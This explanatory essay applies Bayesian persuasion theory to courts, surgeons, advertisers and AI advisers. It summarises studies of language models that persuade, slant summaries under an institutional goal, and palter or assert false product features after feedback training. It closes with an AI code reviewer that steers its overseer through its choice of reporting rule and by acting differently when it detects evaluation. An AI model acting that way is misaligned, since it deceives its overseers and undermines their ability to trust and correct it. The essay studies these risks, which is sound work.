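In the courtroom example, the judge does far better if she commits first than if the prosecutor does. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Information Bargaining*, argue that the standard model therefore conflates two advantages of the sender, knowing more than the receiver and making the first proposal. They compare the standard model to an ultimatum, in which the receiver can only accept the sender's rule or ignore it.

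In a long relationship, the sender is not guaranteed to make the first proposal. The receiver can announce her own terms before he does, or refuse to cooperate for a while to get a more honest reporting rule later. Lin and colleagues predict that the two sides will reach a fairer outcome if they take turns making proposals.

They tested this by having language models play both sides, with instructions to be rational and self-interested. They first gave five models 62 bargaining and persuasion problems with known solutions. Only two, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, matched the solutions closely enough to continue, with correlations of 0.89 and 0.85. The other three had correlations below 0.5.

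The main test has the same payoffs as an example in which a professor recommends students to an employer and a third of the students are strong. The employer gains 1 from hiring a strong student and loses 1 from hiring a weak one. Honest recommendations give each side 1/3, while the professor's best rule gives him 2/3 and the employer nothing. When the same side always made the proposals, o3's proposer averaged 0.66. When the sides took turns, the side that made the final proposal averaged 0.49 over 12 runs.

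Six runs near 1/3 and six near 2/3 would produce the average of 0.49 and the reported spread of 0.17, so the typical run may not have ended near 0.49, and taking turns may have led to an even split only about half the time. The test also shows only how two models solve a game whose rules they know, not whether a real sender would let the receiver propose terms.

### Checks the sender does not control

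The judge might instead get information of her own. Suppose an independent investigator looks for an alibi after the prosecutor's test. He finds one for half of all innocent defendants and never for a guilty one. The prosecutor knows how good the investigator is but can't influence him.

If the prosecutor kept his usual test, the investigator would clear 15 of the 30 innocent people it flags, and the judge's accuracy would rise to 85 percent. But a flagged defendant without an alibi would then be guilty with probability 2/3, which is more than the prosecutor needs. So he discloses less by ordering a cruder test that flags 60 of the 70 innocent people. The investigator clears 30 of them, and the judge convicts the other 30 along with the 30 guilty. Her accuracy is 70 percent again, so she gains nothing from the check.

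Now suppose that the investigator looks for proof of guilt. He finds it for half of the guilty and never for an innocent person, so a failed search is evidence of innocence. Under the prosecutor's usual test, 15 of the 60 people flagged are proved guilty. Only 15 of the remaining 45 are guilty, so the judge acquits all 45. To prevent this, the prosecutor flags 15 innocent people instead of 30. Half of the flagged people without proof against them are then guilty, so the judge convicts everyone flagged. The prosecutor's conviction rate falls to 45 percent, and the judge's accuracy rises to 85 percent.

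An alibi search helps the prosecutor because it removes innocent people from the group he has flagged, which makes the rest look guiltier. If the search is for proof of guilt instead, the people it fails to convict look more innocent, and he needs a better test to make up for that.

In both cases, the judge does exactly as well as she would with the investigator alone. Without the prosecutor's report, the alibi search would change none of her verdicts, and the search for proof would let her convict 15 guilty people. If a much better alibi search clears 80 percent of innocent people, the prosecutor can gain nothing from any test. If he stays silent, she convicts 44 percent of defendants and reaches the right verdict for 86 percent.

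Outside information can also change how much a sender reveals when disclosing or hiding evidence is costly. If the receiver will learn much of the truth anyway, the sender's disclosure changes her beliefs less. He then has less reason to disclose evidence if disclosure is costly, and less reason to hide it if hiding is costly. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* identifies a single mechanism behind both effects.

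### Limiting what the sender can learn

A receiver can sometimes gain from a less well-informed sender, and *Limiting Sender's information in Bayesian persuasion* (Ichihashi, 2019) shows when. In its model, someone limits how informative the sender's test can be, and the sender then chooses what to disclose within that limit.

Suppose a surgeon advises a hundred patients. Thirty need an operation. Another thirty don't need one, but operating on them is profitable and safe for him. The other forty don't need one either, and operating on them would lead to complications and lawsuits. A patient gains 1 from an operation she needs and loses 1 from one she doesn't. The surgeon gains 1 from each operation in the first two groups and loses 2 from each in the third.

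A surgeon who can tell all three groups apart recommends surgery to the first two. Half of those patients need it, so they are just willing to agree, and on average they gain nothing. If he can learn only whether a patient needs the operation, he can't separate the profitable cases from the dangerous ones among those who don't, and he would lose an average of 0.71 by operating on one of them. He therefore recommends surgery only to the thirty who need it, and all of them gain.

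Ichihashi proves that with two actions, whenever a cap on the sender's knowledge can help the receiver, the best cap gives the same outcome as a reversed game in which she persuades the sender. In the reversed surgery example, the surgeon makes the decision and the patient chooses what he learns. She would tell him only whether she needs the operation, and he would then decide as she wants. In court, the judge gains nothing from the reversed game because no information could make the prosecutor want an acquittal, and no cap on the prosecutor's knowledge helps her either.

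Whether the surgeon's cap helps patients depends on how many of them are profitable and how many are dangerous. If sixty were profitable and only ten dangerous, he would gain on average from an unnecessary operation. He would then recommend surgery to thirty of those seventy patients, and the patients who agreed would again gain nothing on average. A cap could also harm patients if the surgeon disliked every unnecessary operation. Without a cap, he would recommend surgery only to those who needed it, and a cap that kept him from finding some of them would deprive them of a useful operation.

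*Optimal Information Design in Sender-Receiver Cheap Talk Interactions* (2024) studies such filters when neither side can commit. The cap on what the surgeon knows also works without commitment, because once he knows only whether a patient needs the operation, it is in his interest to tell her the truth.

### Limiting what the sender can say

A regulator might instead limit how many messages a sender can use. This does not help the receiver in the court example, because the prosecutor needs only two messages and a single message would carry no information. With three or more states, a limit can help the receiver. *Persuasion with Coarse Communication* (Aybas and Turkel, 2019) gives an example in which an advertiser decides which advertisement each kind of customer sees.

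Of every 200 customers, 130 have no use for the product, 20 are a weak match and 50 are a strong match. The advertiser wants customers to click or buy and doesn't care which. A customer clicks if she is at least two-thirds sure she is a weak match, and buys if she is at least two-thirds sure she is a strong match.

| Advertisements allowed | "Click" advertisement | "Buy" advertisement | Remaining customers | Customers who click or buy |
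|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 20 weak matches, 10 mismatches | 50 strong matches, 25 mismatches | 95 mismatches | 105 |
| Two | None | 50 strong matches, 20 weak matches, 5 mismatches | 125 mismatches | 75 |

With only two advertisements, the weak matches take up most of the room that the advertiser would otherwise fill with mismatched customers. Under the payoffs that Aybas and Turkel assume, the average customer's payoff rises from about 44 to 56, compared with 70 under full disclosure. Neither the rule with two advertisements nor the one with more is a garbling of the other, so fewer messages don't simply mean less information.

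However, the customer may not gain from the limit. The advertiser would get the same 75 responses by showing the "buy" advertisement to the 50 strong matches and 25 mismatches, and grouping the weak matches with everyone else. The average customer's payoff would then be only about 31, less than with three advertisements. The customer does gain if the advertiser even slightly prefers weak matches to mismatches, perhaps because fewer weak matches return what they buy.

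If the two sides want the same thing, limiting the number of possible messages can never help the receiver and may hurt her. A doctor with only two possible messages can't always recommend the best of three treatments. Aybas and Turkel also find that, when each action requires strong enough belief in a particular state, a sender with few messages reserves them for the most likely states and groups the unlikely ones together, so the receiver may hear little about rare risks.

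Coarse categories can also give a sender a threshold to aim at. Aybas and Turkel cite a study by Griffin and Tang of 916 collateralized debt obligations, which are bundles of loans sold in slices of different risk. On average, 75.5 percent of each deal received the top AAA rating, although the rating agency's own model supported only 63.4 percent. One would expect this from a sender who puts as much weaker debt into the top category as it can without losing buyers' trust.

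### An AI that may lie about what it finds

All these remedies assume that the sender follows his rule, or at least that the receiver can predict what he wants. Two recent models drop both assumptions. In each, the receiver can't tell whether an AI adviser is aligned with her or trying to harm her, and a misaligned AI can lie.

In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2025) consider a designer who decides which facts about patients an AI may use. She knows that a risky treatment works for 40 percent of patients. She gains 1 for each patient she treats correctly, loses 1 for each she treats wrongly, and gets 0 for each she leaves untreated. She gives the AI an attribute that divides patients into groups of 40 and 60 percent. She doesn't know how the attribute relates to the treatment, and she asks the AI what share of each group needs treating.

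In the best case, the smaller group consists of exactly the patients who need treatment. An aligned AI reports this, and her average payoff is 2/5. In the worst case, the attribute is just as informative, but a misaligned AI reports that nobody in the smaller group needs treatment and that two-thirds of the larger group do. Since two-thirds of 60 percent is 40 percent, the report agrees with everything she can check. She treats the larger group, none of whom need it, and her payoff is −3/5.

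She can limit the damage by choosing an attribute that singles out fewer patients. Suppose it separates just under 20 percent of patients from the rest. The AI can still persuade her to treat the small group, for a gain or loss of about 0.2. But it can't persuade her to treat the large group, because at least half of that group would have to need treatment, which would be more than 40 percent of all patients.

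The best choice depends on the probability that the AI is misaligned. If that probability is below 1/3, the designer should use the 40/60 attribute, even though moving from the smaller group to this larger one adds only 0.2 to the best case and takes 0.4 from the worst. Between 1/3 and 1/2 she should use the smaller group, and above 1/2 she should give the AI nothing. If fewer than a third of patients need treatment, each extra patient the AI can single out, up to the number who need treatment, adds as much to the best case as it takes from the worst.

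When a hospital has several kinds of patient, the designer should restrict the AI first where existing data clearly favor one decision. If 65 percent of a subgroup need treatment, she should restrict the AI once the probability of misalignment passes about 13 percent. She should wait until that probability reaches about 48 percent in a subgroup where 52 percent need treatment, because a safe attribute there could single out only 4 percent of patients and would give an aligned AI almost no information to use.

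She can do better if she knows something about how informative an attribute can be. Suppose 30 percent of patients need treatment, and she can choose attributes that may prove a patient needs it but never that he doesn't. Treating the wrong group then does less harm, since some people in it need treatment anyway. Fudenberg and Liang's formulas show that she should keep using the AI until the probability of misalignment reaches about 71 percent, instead of 50.

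These figures are for an aligned AI and the most helpful attribute possible. If the attribute is unrelated to the treatment, even an honest AI can't improve on what she already knows.

### Trusting only moderate reports

In *Robust Trust*, Dworczak and Smolin (2026) take the AI's information as given and ask how the receiver should read its reports. An aligned AI states its true probabilities, and a misaligned one can state anything. The receiver knows the chance that the AI is aligned and chooses the response that gives her the highest expected payoff if a misaligned AI reports whatever would hurt her most.

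Dworczak and Smolin prove that the receiver's best response is always equivalent to using a *trust region*, a set of beliefs that she accepts as reported. If the AI reports a belief outside the region, she acts as if it had reported the closest belief inside it, where distance depends on how much she would lose by acting on the wrong belief.

In their medical example, a doctor decides whether a patient needs further tests. She has her own estimate from an interview, and the AI has one from a scan. Sick and healthy patients are equally common, both kinds of mistake are equally bad, and each adviser's honest estimates are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

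| Probability that the AI is aligned | Reports the doctor takes at face value |
|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | None |
| 0.6 | 0.45 to 0.55 |
| 0.75 | 0.36 to 0.64 |
| 0.9 | 0.24 to 0.76 |
| 0.99 | 0.08 to 0.92 |

If the AI is aligned with probability 0.75 and reports a 95 percent chance of illness, the doctor treats the report as a 64 percent chance. She then orders tests only if her own estimate is at least 36 percent. If she had taken the report at face value, an estimate of 5 percent would have been enough.

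A misaligned AI does the most harm with the reports that move the doctor's belief furthest, so extreme reports are the most likely to be lies. When the doctor allows for this, Bayes's rule is enough to bring her belief back to the edge of the region. She therefore has no reason to abandon her policy once a report arrives, whereas the judge who promised to convict only on certain proof was tempted to break that promise.

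With two states, the receiver should ignore an AI that is no more likely to be aligned than not, because a misaligned AI can cancel out the honest report by stating the opposite. This is harder when there are many states. Suppose exactly one of ten suppliers is a fraud, and an aligned AI would know which and name it. If the AI is aligned with probability 0.2, and names an innocent supplier whenever it is misaligned, the supplier it names is the fraud 20 percent of the time. That is twice the prior of 10 percent, so the report is worth having.

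A receiver who has only two actions and no information of her own should usually trust the AI completely or not at all. In the treatment example, suppose the AI knows exactly who needs treatment. If she follows its advice, she gains 0.4 when it is aligned and loses 0.6 when it isn't, so she should follow it only if it is aligned with probability above 0.6. Fudenberg and Liang's designer can still gain a little when that probability is between 0.5 and 0.6, by restricting the AI to a small group of patients.

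### What the receiver has to know

Each remedy replaces one thing the receiver doesn't know with another that she has to.

| Remedy | What she has to know | What happens if she is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Promise a higher standard | The sender's rule and the best evidence he can produce | She may reject every report |
| Set a quota | How common the good state is, and which cases the sender prefers | Guilty people go free, or she gains nothing |
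| Use an independent check | Its error rates, and that the sender can't influence it | The sender can exploit her misplaced confidence |
| Cap what the sender learns | His payoff in each state, and how common each state is | She may lose useful advice |
| Limit the number of messages | Both sides' payoffs, and how the sender chooses between equally good rules | She may learn less than before |
| Restrict the AI's attributes | The overall rate of need, the size of each group and the chance of misalignment | She gives the AI too much influence or too little |
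| Use a trust region | The chance of alignment and how an honest AI's reports would be distributed | She trusts lies or discards good advice |

A promise is the best choice for a judge who can inspect the prosecutor's test and is legally bound to keep her word. She doesn't need to know how much he values a conviction, only that he prefers some convictions to none. Limiting what the sender can learn requires the receiver to know far more about his motives, since a patient who misjudges which operations her surgeon finds profitable may hide the wrong fact from him.

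In both AI models, the designer doesn't need to know what a misaligned system wants, because she plans for the worst it could do. But she does have to estimate the probability that it is misaligned, and small errors matter. If the designer in the treatment example believes that a fully informed AI is aligned with probability 0.7, she follows its advice and expects to gain 0.1 per patient. If the true probability is 0.5, she loses 0.1 per patient instead.

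## Do people and language models persuade and respond as the theory predicts?

The theory makes a direct prediction only about a sender who announces a reporting rule and has to keep to it. Several economists have imposed that condition on people in laboratory experiments. Most studies of language models give the model some facts and a goal but don't hold it to a reporting rule. They therefore measure slanted argument or selective truth, which may matter as much in practice, but they don't test the prosecutor's rule.

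### Red balls and blue balls

Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2022), in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, tested the theory on 384 students at New York University. A computer draws one ball from an urn holding one red ball and two blue ones. The receiver earns $2 if she guesses the ball's colour correctly, and the sender earns $2 if she guesses red. Her prior for red is 1/3, and her threshold for guessing red is 1/2. The sender's best rule always reports a red ball as "red" and reports a blue ball as "red" half the time, so the receiver should guess red in two-thirds of cases.

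The sender set his rule with two sliders, one for each colour of ball, and the receiver saw it. The available messages were "red", "blue" and a blank. In some treatments the sender then learned the colour and could secretly choose again. The message came from the announced rule with a probability that both players knew (20, 80 or 100 percent) and otherwise from his second choice. This setup matches the laboratory whose reports the prosecutor could sometimes alter. The sender could lie in half of the treatments, while in the rest the software let him send only the true colour or a blank.

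Fréchette and colleagues measured how informative the messages were by the correlation between the ball's colour and the receiver's guess, which is 1 if she is always right and 0 if her guesses are unrelated to the ball. The theory predicts these values:

| Chance that the announced rule decides the message | Sender can lie | Sender can't lie |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 1 |
| 80% | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

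The theory predicts that stronger commitment will make senders more informative if they can lie and less informative if they can't. This is a demanding test because a general taste for honesty, or general carelessness, would shift informativeness in the same direction in both cases. Each student kept one role for 25 rounds and played each round with a randomly chosen partner. The analysis uses the last ten rounds.

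The results matched the direction of both predictions. The clearest evidence comes from the 80 percent treatments, where the same person chose twice. When senders could lie, their announced rules scored 0.43 and their secret second choices 0.02, assuming a receiver who updates correctly. When they couldn't lie, the scores were 0.83 and 0.99. Receivers also reacted sensibly, relying more on the announced rule when it was more likely to determine the message.

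However, the best announced rules in those two treatments would have scored about 0.60 and 0.71, so senders who could lie revealed less than the theory predicts, and senders who couldn't revealed more. Under full commitment, the ability to lie should make no difference, because a sender who can't say "red" about a blue ball can use the blank message instead. But in the experiment, messages were more informative when the software blocked lies.

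Fréchette and colleagues attribute much of this to what they call *commitment blindness*, meaning that some senders behaved as if their announcement didn't bind them. If such a sender can't lie, he proves that every red ball is red, and he wins a third of the rounds when he could have won two-thirds. If he can lie, he says "red" about every ball, and a receiver who has read his rule guesses blue every time, so he wins no rounds. The mistake always hurts the sender, but it helps the receiver only when the sender can't lie. A dislike of lying doesn't fit the data as well, because it would have made senders who could lie too candid, and under strong commitment they weren't candid enough. The researchers' simulation, based on a statistical model fitted to the senders' typical strategies, reproduced a considerable part of the gap.

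The scores need a little care, because a near miss counts as a complete failure in the correlation. A sender who reports 52 percent of blue balls as "red", instead of 50, has almost found the best rule. But a report of "red" then means a 49 percent chance that the ball is red, so a correct receiver guesses blue whatever the report, and the rule scores 0. Some of the shortfall may come from people who aimed at the threshold and missed. Fréchette and colleagues raise this problem and report that other measures lead to the same qualitative conclusions.

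With weak commitment, the students behaved much like subjects in earlier experiments. Senders who could lie were more truthful than theory predicts, while those who couldn't lie withheld more information than it predicts. Fréchette and colleagues cite an experiment by Jin and colleagues (2020) in which receivers were not suspicious enough of silence, which made it worthwhile for senders to stay silent. Unravelling, in which every seller but the worst discloses what they know, therefore tends to stop partway among real people. Field studies of food labels and restaurant hygiene grades have also found that unravelling fails.

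### Stopping short of indifference

Under the prosecutor's rule, the judge is exactly indifferent between convicting and acquitting whenever she convicts. The theory assumes that she then does what he wants, but a real person might not.

Nguyen (2017), in *Bayesian Persuasion: Evidence from the Laboratory*, ran an experiment in which the sender has two red cards and three blue ones and puts each in a red or a blue envelope. The computer picks one envelope. The receiver, who has seen how the sender filled all five, guesses the colour of the card in the chosen envelope. She earns a point if she is correct, and the sender earns a point if she guesses red.

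The textbook rule puts both red cards and two of the blue ones in red envelopes. A red envelope is then equally likely to hold a red or a blue card, so the receiver is indifferent between the two guesses. If she always guesses red, the sender wins 80 percent of the time. If he moves one of those blue cards to a blue envelope, a red envelope holds a red card two times in three. This gives her a good reason to guess red, and he wins 60 percent of the time. The textbook rule does better only if an indifferent receiver guesses red more than three times in four. Nguyen assumed that she wouldn't, and so counted the safer rule as optimal.

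Senders were slow to find the best rule. In pilot sessions with 16 paid rounds and six kinds of rule to choose from, their choices looked random, although receivers were already behaving as predicted. Nguyen then cut the list to four, extended play to 80 paid rounds and showed senders how much each rule had earned on average. By the end of these longer sessions, which had 84 subjects, about 70 percent of senders were choosing the best rule. Receivers' guesses matched the theory's predictions in 91 percent of rounds.

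Interpreting a reporting rule therefore seems easier than designing one, at least when the receiver can work out the odds by counting cards. Fréchette and colleagues' receivers had to work from probabilities, and many didn't follow Bayes's rule, though better evidence did move them in the right direction.

Two other experiments, which Fréchette and colleagues summarise, simplified the task. Aristidou and colleagues (2019) built part of the predicted behaviour into it. Their senders came close to equilibrium on average and took more from receivers by controlling information than by offering money. Au and Li (2018) let senders choose the receiver's posteriors directly, so that nobody had to apply Bayes's rule. The results still departed from the standard theory, so difficulty with arithmetic can't be the whole explanation. Au and Li's model adds reciprocity, the tendency to repay good or bad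 treatment in kind.

None of these results show how often people comply when they are exactly indifferent. A sender who can finely adjust his rule has little need to know, since giving the receiver a slight reason to comply barely lowers his own payoff. Nguyen's sender loses 20 points only because he has to move a whole card. A sender loses more if people want a clearly worthwhile gain before they act, because that effectively raises the threshold for action.

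### Rivals and fact-checkers in the laboratory

*Competition in Persuasion: An Experiment* (Wu and Ye, 2021) tested competition as a remedy for steering by comparing one committed sender with two rivals who report publicly, one after the other. The single sender used a noisy rule and the receiver followed his suggestions, as the theory predicts. With two senders, the receiver got more information and earned more, but she didn't get the full disclosure that the theory predicts for these rivals.

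The other remedy is an independent check, which the prosecutor could sometimes cancel out by flagging more innocent people. Samad and Rentschler tested this kind of response in *Bayesian Persuasion with Fact-Checking*, using a device that flags some false messages. In theory, the device shouldn't make persuasion less effective, because the sender can lie more often to make up for the messages it catches, but the senders in their experiment didn't lie more often.

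Samad and Rentschler consider this consistent with an aversion to lying. Commitment blindness might produce the same behaviour, since a sender who hasn't understood how to use his rule is unlikely to recalculate it when a checker appears. The difference matters to anyone who wants to rely on fact-checkers, because an aversion to lying might last, but a failure to calculate could disappear with practice, good advice or a computer that solves the linear program.

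### Language models that argue for a claim

Lin, Zhu and colleagues ran the language-model study closest to these experiments, a bargaining game. OpenAI's o3 (2025) came very close to the theoretical payoff when the sender always made the proposals, so at least one model could find the partly revealing rule in a small, clearly stated game.

Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, studied a looser form of persuasion. They took disputed claims from four collections of human debate, including posts from an online forum where people invite others to change their minds. One model, the sender, argues for a claim, and another, the receiver, rates its support for the claim from 1 to 7 before and after the exchange. The sender writes either one message or three, with the receiver replying in between. The instructions describe Bayesian persuasion, but the sender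 never announces a reporting rule and is not bound by one.

The table gives the average rise in support over 475 claims. The receiver was always Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from July 2024.

| Sender | Released | One message | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 0.23 | 1.27 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.14 | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.06 | 0.62 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | December 2024 | 0.06 | 0.44 |
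| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | May 2024 | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | September 2024 | 0.02 | 0.23 |

A single message had little effect on the receiver. Over three rounds, the stronger models were much more persuasive than the weaker ones. Persuasion gains also tended to be larger when the receiver already had medium or high confidence in the claim, which fits the theory's point that a sender does best with someone who is nearly persuaded.

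In another respect, the numbers fit the theory badly. By Bayes's rule, reports can't raise a correct belief on average. If the receiver's stated support rises evenly with its belief, a truthful, committed sender can therefore gain only from rounding between the seven answers, by producing beliefs just high enough to round up, and this gain is less than one point. DeepSeek-R1 gained 1.27 points, so if the scale is roughly even, the receiver either began with too little support for the claims or didn't allow for having heard only one side, although its instructions told it to act as a Bayesian and to remember the sender's motives.

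Cheng and You also trained a small model, Llama-3.2-3B (September 2024), by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for persuading the receiver. Over three rounds its average gain rose from 0.21 to 0.38, close to that of the 70-billion-parameter Llama without such training. The trained model also improved with receivers that weren't used in training. With Mistral-7B as the receiver, one of the two training methods raised the gain from 1.34 to 1.67. With Qwen2.5-7B the improvement was small, from 0.80 to about 0.87.

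In these figures, a sender's effect also depends heavily on the receiver. Even before training, the 3-billion-parameter sender moved Mistral-7B by 1.34 points, more than DeepSeek-R1 moved Llama-3.1-8B. A ranking of senders based on a single model receiver may therefore be a poor guide to how well they would persuade people.

To check that the model receiver was a reasonable stand-in for a person, Cheng and You asked 45 people to read 149 transcripts. The readers judged that its opinion had moved in a reasonable direction 77 percent of the time after the first round and 85 percent after the third. They rated the reasonableness of the size of the change at about 5 out of 7. But the readers were judging the model's change of opinion rather than being persuaded themselves, and a change can look sensible to someone who has read the same one-sided argument. The sender's training reward also doesn't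 depend on whether its claims are true, such as DeepSeek-R1's assertion in one sample transcript that a German school programme cut the stigma around bullying by 40 percent.

### A slogan and a solver

In *Information Design with Large Language Models* (Dütting, Hossain and colleagues, 2025), the sender commits to an ordinary reporting rule, but the language model doesn't design it. The sender also uses a *framing*, such as a slogan, which is the same in every state and changes the receiver's prior. The receiver then interprets the report by Bayes's rule, starting from that changed prior.

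In court, the framing might be an opening speech that raises the judge's prior from 0.3 to 0.35 while the true share of guilty defendants stays at 30 percent. The prosecutor can then flag 54 percent of innocent defendants instead of 43 percent. His conviction rate rises from 60 to 68 percent, and the judge's accuracy falls from 70 to 62 percent, below what she would achieve with no report. Every message still follows the announced rule, but the judge was protected only while her prior was correct.

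Dütting and colleagues prove that when a sender's rule is already fixed, even an approximately best framing is hard to compute, and his payoff can jump when the receiver's prior shifts slightly. If he recalculates the rule for each framing, his payoff changes smoothly with her prior, so small errors in predicting that prior lower his payoff only slightly.

In their experiment, an invented outdoor clothing brand wants to sell to fashion-conscious customers. A language model writes a slogan and product description, and GPT-5.2 (December 2025) estimates what such customers would believe about the clothes after reading them. A standard solver computes the best rule for matching discounts to products, and another model lowers the text's score if it departs from the facts. The first model then revises its text using the result. Both GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) started from a real company's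 text, written for a different kind of customer, and improved on it. Claude made bolder changes and ended with the higher score.

The only people involved were 55 participants who read the original text and said which kinds of product seemed more likely. GPT-5.2's estimate of customers' beliefs came very close to the beliefs that Dütting and colleagues inferred from those answers, and Claude's estimate ranked the product types in the same order. This supports using a model to predict how people will read a text. But the sales figures were calculated, and no customer saw the improved slogans or decided whether to buy.

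### The same six facts

In ordinary use, an AI adviser is more likely to receive a set of facts and an employer's objective than a linear program. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) isolates the effect of the objective. Its 160 scenarios cover eight fields and include a family choosing health insurance and a client choosing a pension fund. Each scenario has three facts that favour the choice and three that count against it. A model summarises the six facts twice. The first time, it is asked only to support the decision. The second time, it is given a role and a goal, but no instruction to mislead. For example, it may be an enrolment specialist whose programme aims to sign up more families.

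Giannouris and colleagues tested eight models, four of them both with and without a reasoning mode, for a total of 12 configurations. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek v4 date from 2026, the Qwen3 models from 2025 and the Llama 3.1 models from 2024. The table shows how far the goal shifted each summary from the neutral one. A positive figure means a shift towards the institution's side, except for specificity, where it means that the summary left out more numbers.

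| What changed | Lowest | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection: favourable facts included more often than adverse ones | −0.004 | 0.031 | 0.006 |
| Specificity: numbers dropped | −0.005 | 0.039 | 0.016 |
| Emphasis: share of the text given to favourable facts | −0.028 | 0.146 | 0.056 |
| Order: favourable facts placed before adverse ones | 0.035 | 0.171 | 0.106 |
| Framing: wording that helps the goal | 0.146 | 0.305 | 0.202 |

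Giving the models a goal hardly changed their selection of facts. They included 98.5 percent of the adverse facts with a goal, compared with 99.6 percent without one. Even the largest change in selection, for Llama 3.1 8B, amounts to about one fact in every eleven summaries. The order of facts changed more. The chance that a favourable fact came before an adverse one rose by about 11 percentage points on average. Framing changed most, and the change was significant in all 12 configurations. The average change of 0.2 is equivalent to the wording of one fact in five going from neutral to favourable.

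The insurance scenario shows what this looks like. In the neutral summary, the most the family might have to pay in a year is $8,900. With the goal it becomes "just $8,900", and the lack of cover outside the insurer's network turns into an "emergency safety net". Both facts are still there. (That summary also states that the restriction keeps premiums low, which wasn't among the six facts.)

This is almost the reverse of Bayesian persuasion. The prosecutor steers the judge by controlling which facts reach her, and his wording has no effect. A fully rational reader who has all six facts, and knows what they mean for her, should make the same decision whichever summary she reads. The effects that Giannouris and colleagues found can steer only someone who gives weight to order and tone. The small effect on selection may also be partly due to the task, since a short summary has room for six short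 facts. A model that has to reduce 300 pages to one must leave out nearly everything, and the benchmark doesn't show how a goal would affect what it keeps.

Two people compared the summaries in the 25 pairs that scored highest for distortion and the 25 that scored lowest, without knowing which summary in each pair was goal-driven. They picked the goal-driven summary as giving a better impression than the facts warranted in 56 percent of their judgments of the high-scoring pairs and 14 percent of their judgments of the low-scoring pairs. Both readers were giving opinions about the text and had no decision to make.

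Neither size nor reasoning reliably reduced the distortion. The two GPT-5.4 models had the lowest averages, while DeepSeek v4 had the highest with reasoning on and a much lower one with it off. Legal scenarios showed almost no effect for most models, and scenarios about the media, the workplace and finance showed the most. Giannouris and colleagues also tried a simple instruction to cover every fact without softening or amplifying any, and it cut the framing effect by nearly two-thirds in the two small models they tested it on. The institution that sets the goal would have to choose to include that instruction.

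### Training on people's approval

A model may also acquire a slant in training, even when its instructions give it no goal. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested two small models, Llama-2-7b (2023) and Llama-3-8b (2024), before and after training on human feedback in *Machine Bullshit*. This training makes a model more likely to give the kinds of answer that evaluators rate highly. In the main test, a simulated shop, a customer wants a certain feature but sees only the price of each product, while the assistant may know whether each product has the feature.

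After training, more than 80 percent of the answers got the top satisfaction rating. *Paltering*, which means misleading someone with statements that are literally true, rose by 57.8 percent. For example, an assistant might praise a fund's strong past returns and leave out its high risk. Paltering rose much less outside the shop, by 7.9 percent in a broader set of 2,400 scenarios and by 4.1 percent on political questions.

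Liang and colleagues then estimated how much each kind of misleading language hurt evaluators' decisions, holding the other kinds fixed. Before training, paltering lowered the value of the decision by 0.49 on their scale, about as much as claims without evidence did. After training, paltering lowered it by 0.89 and had become the most harmful kind they measured.

Another language model did the labelling, and paltering is hard to label. In two checks with 1,200 and 300 participants, people agreed only slightly about which answers were misleading in these ways. The model's labels matched the majority view between 70 and 90 percent of the time, and always matched it when at least 80 percent of people agreed.

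A conflict of interest had a similar effect without any training. When Liang and colleagues told assistants to serve an institution as well as the user, paltering by GPT-4o-mini (2024) rose by 9.7 percent. Claims without evidence rose by about 26 percent for both that model and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024).

The trained models didn't keep to the truth, either. When Llama-3-8b had information that a product lacked the feature a customer wanted, the rate at which it claimed the product had the feature rose from 12 percent before training to 68 percent afterwards. When it had no information either way, the rate rose from 21 to 84 percent. Liang and colleagues also estimated the model's beliefs from the probabilities it gave to possible answers. They concluded that it had stopped committing itself to reporting the facts, more than it had become confused about them. The prosecutor can't misreport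 his findings, because he has to hand over whatever result his test gives.

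## Does fixing the reporting rule stop an AI from steering its overseer?

Suppose a developer could hold an AI, like the prosecutor, to a reporting rule fixed before it sees any case. The AI could no longer invent product features, as the trained shop assistants did, but it could still steer the person it reports to if it had a say in choosing the rule.

Suppose an AI reviews proposed changes to a company's software and reports to an engineer, the overseer, who approves or rejects each change. The numbers are the same as in the court example, so 30 percent of changes are safe, and the engineer approves a change if she thinks it is at least 50 percent likely to be safe.

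1. The AI fixes its reporting rule before it sees a change, and the overseer knows the rule.
2. The AI therefore can't look at an unsafe change and pick the message most likely to get it approved.
3. Many rules meet this condition. One always reveals whether a change is safe. Another says nothing useful. A third reports "passed" for every safe change and for three-sevenths of the unsafe ones.
4. The overseer understands all three rules, but they lead her to approve 30, 0 and 60 percent of changes.
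5. An AI that cares only about approvals picks the third rule. A training process that favours whatever earns approvals picks it too.
6. The overseer then approves twice as many changes as she would with the full facts. Half of those she approves are unsafe, although every message is truthful and the AI never departs from its rule.

Fixing the rule removes the choice of message and leaves the choice of rule.

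### Fixed weights as a form of commitment

A language model's weights are the numbers that determine how it responds. Once a developer fixes the weights, the instructions and the randomness settings, the model gives each possible report a definite probability for any input. These probabilities are a reporting rule in the theory's sense, and the rule stays the same even in awkward cases.

Fixed weights only partly resemble a sender's commitment. They can encode the rule "Write whatever is most likely to win approval." A model with such weights reads the case first and then chooses the most effective message, as a sender does in cheap talk. Its messages may therefore carry no information, even though the rule is fixed.

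The overseer can try to learn the rule by running the model on past changes whose safety she knows. But Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, cite evidence that models can detect when someone is evaluating them and adjust their behaviour. Suppose a model reveals everything in tests and reports "passed" for every change in real use. This is still one fixed rule, though it treats the two situations differently. The overseer concludes from her tests that "passed" always means safe, so in real use she approves every change, and 70 percent of them are unsafe.

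### How training can choose the rule

An AI can come to steer its overseer this way without planning to. Suppose a developer trains the reviewing model by strengthening whatever behaviour earns approvals, and the overseer learns how each version reports. Over 1,000 changes, a version that reveals nothing earns no approvals, one that reveals everything earns 300, and one that follows the prosecutor's rule earns 600. Training therefore pushes the model towards the prosecutor's rule, even though nobody asked for a model that steers. Each of the overseer's 600 approvals is still reasonable given what she knows.

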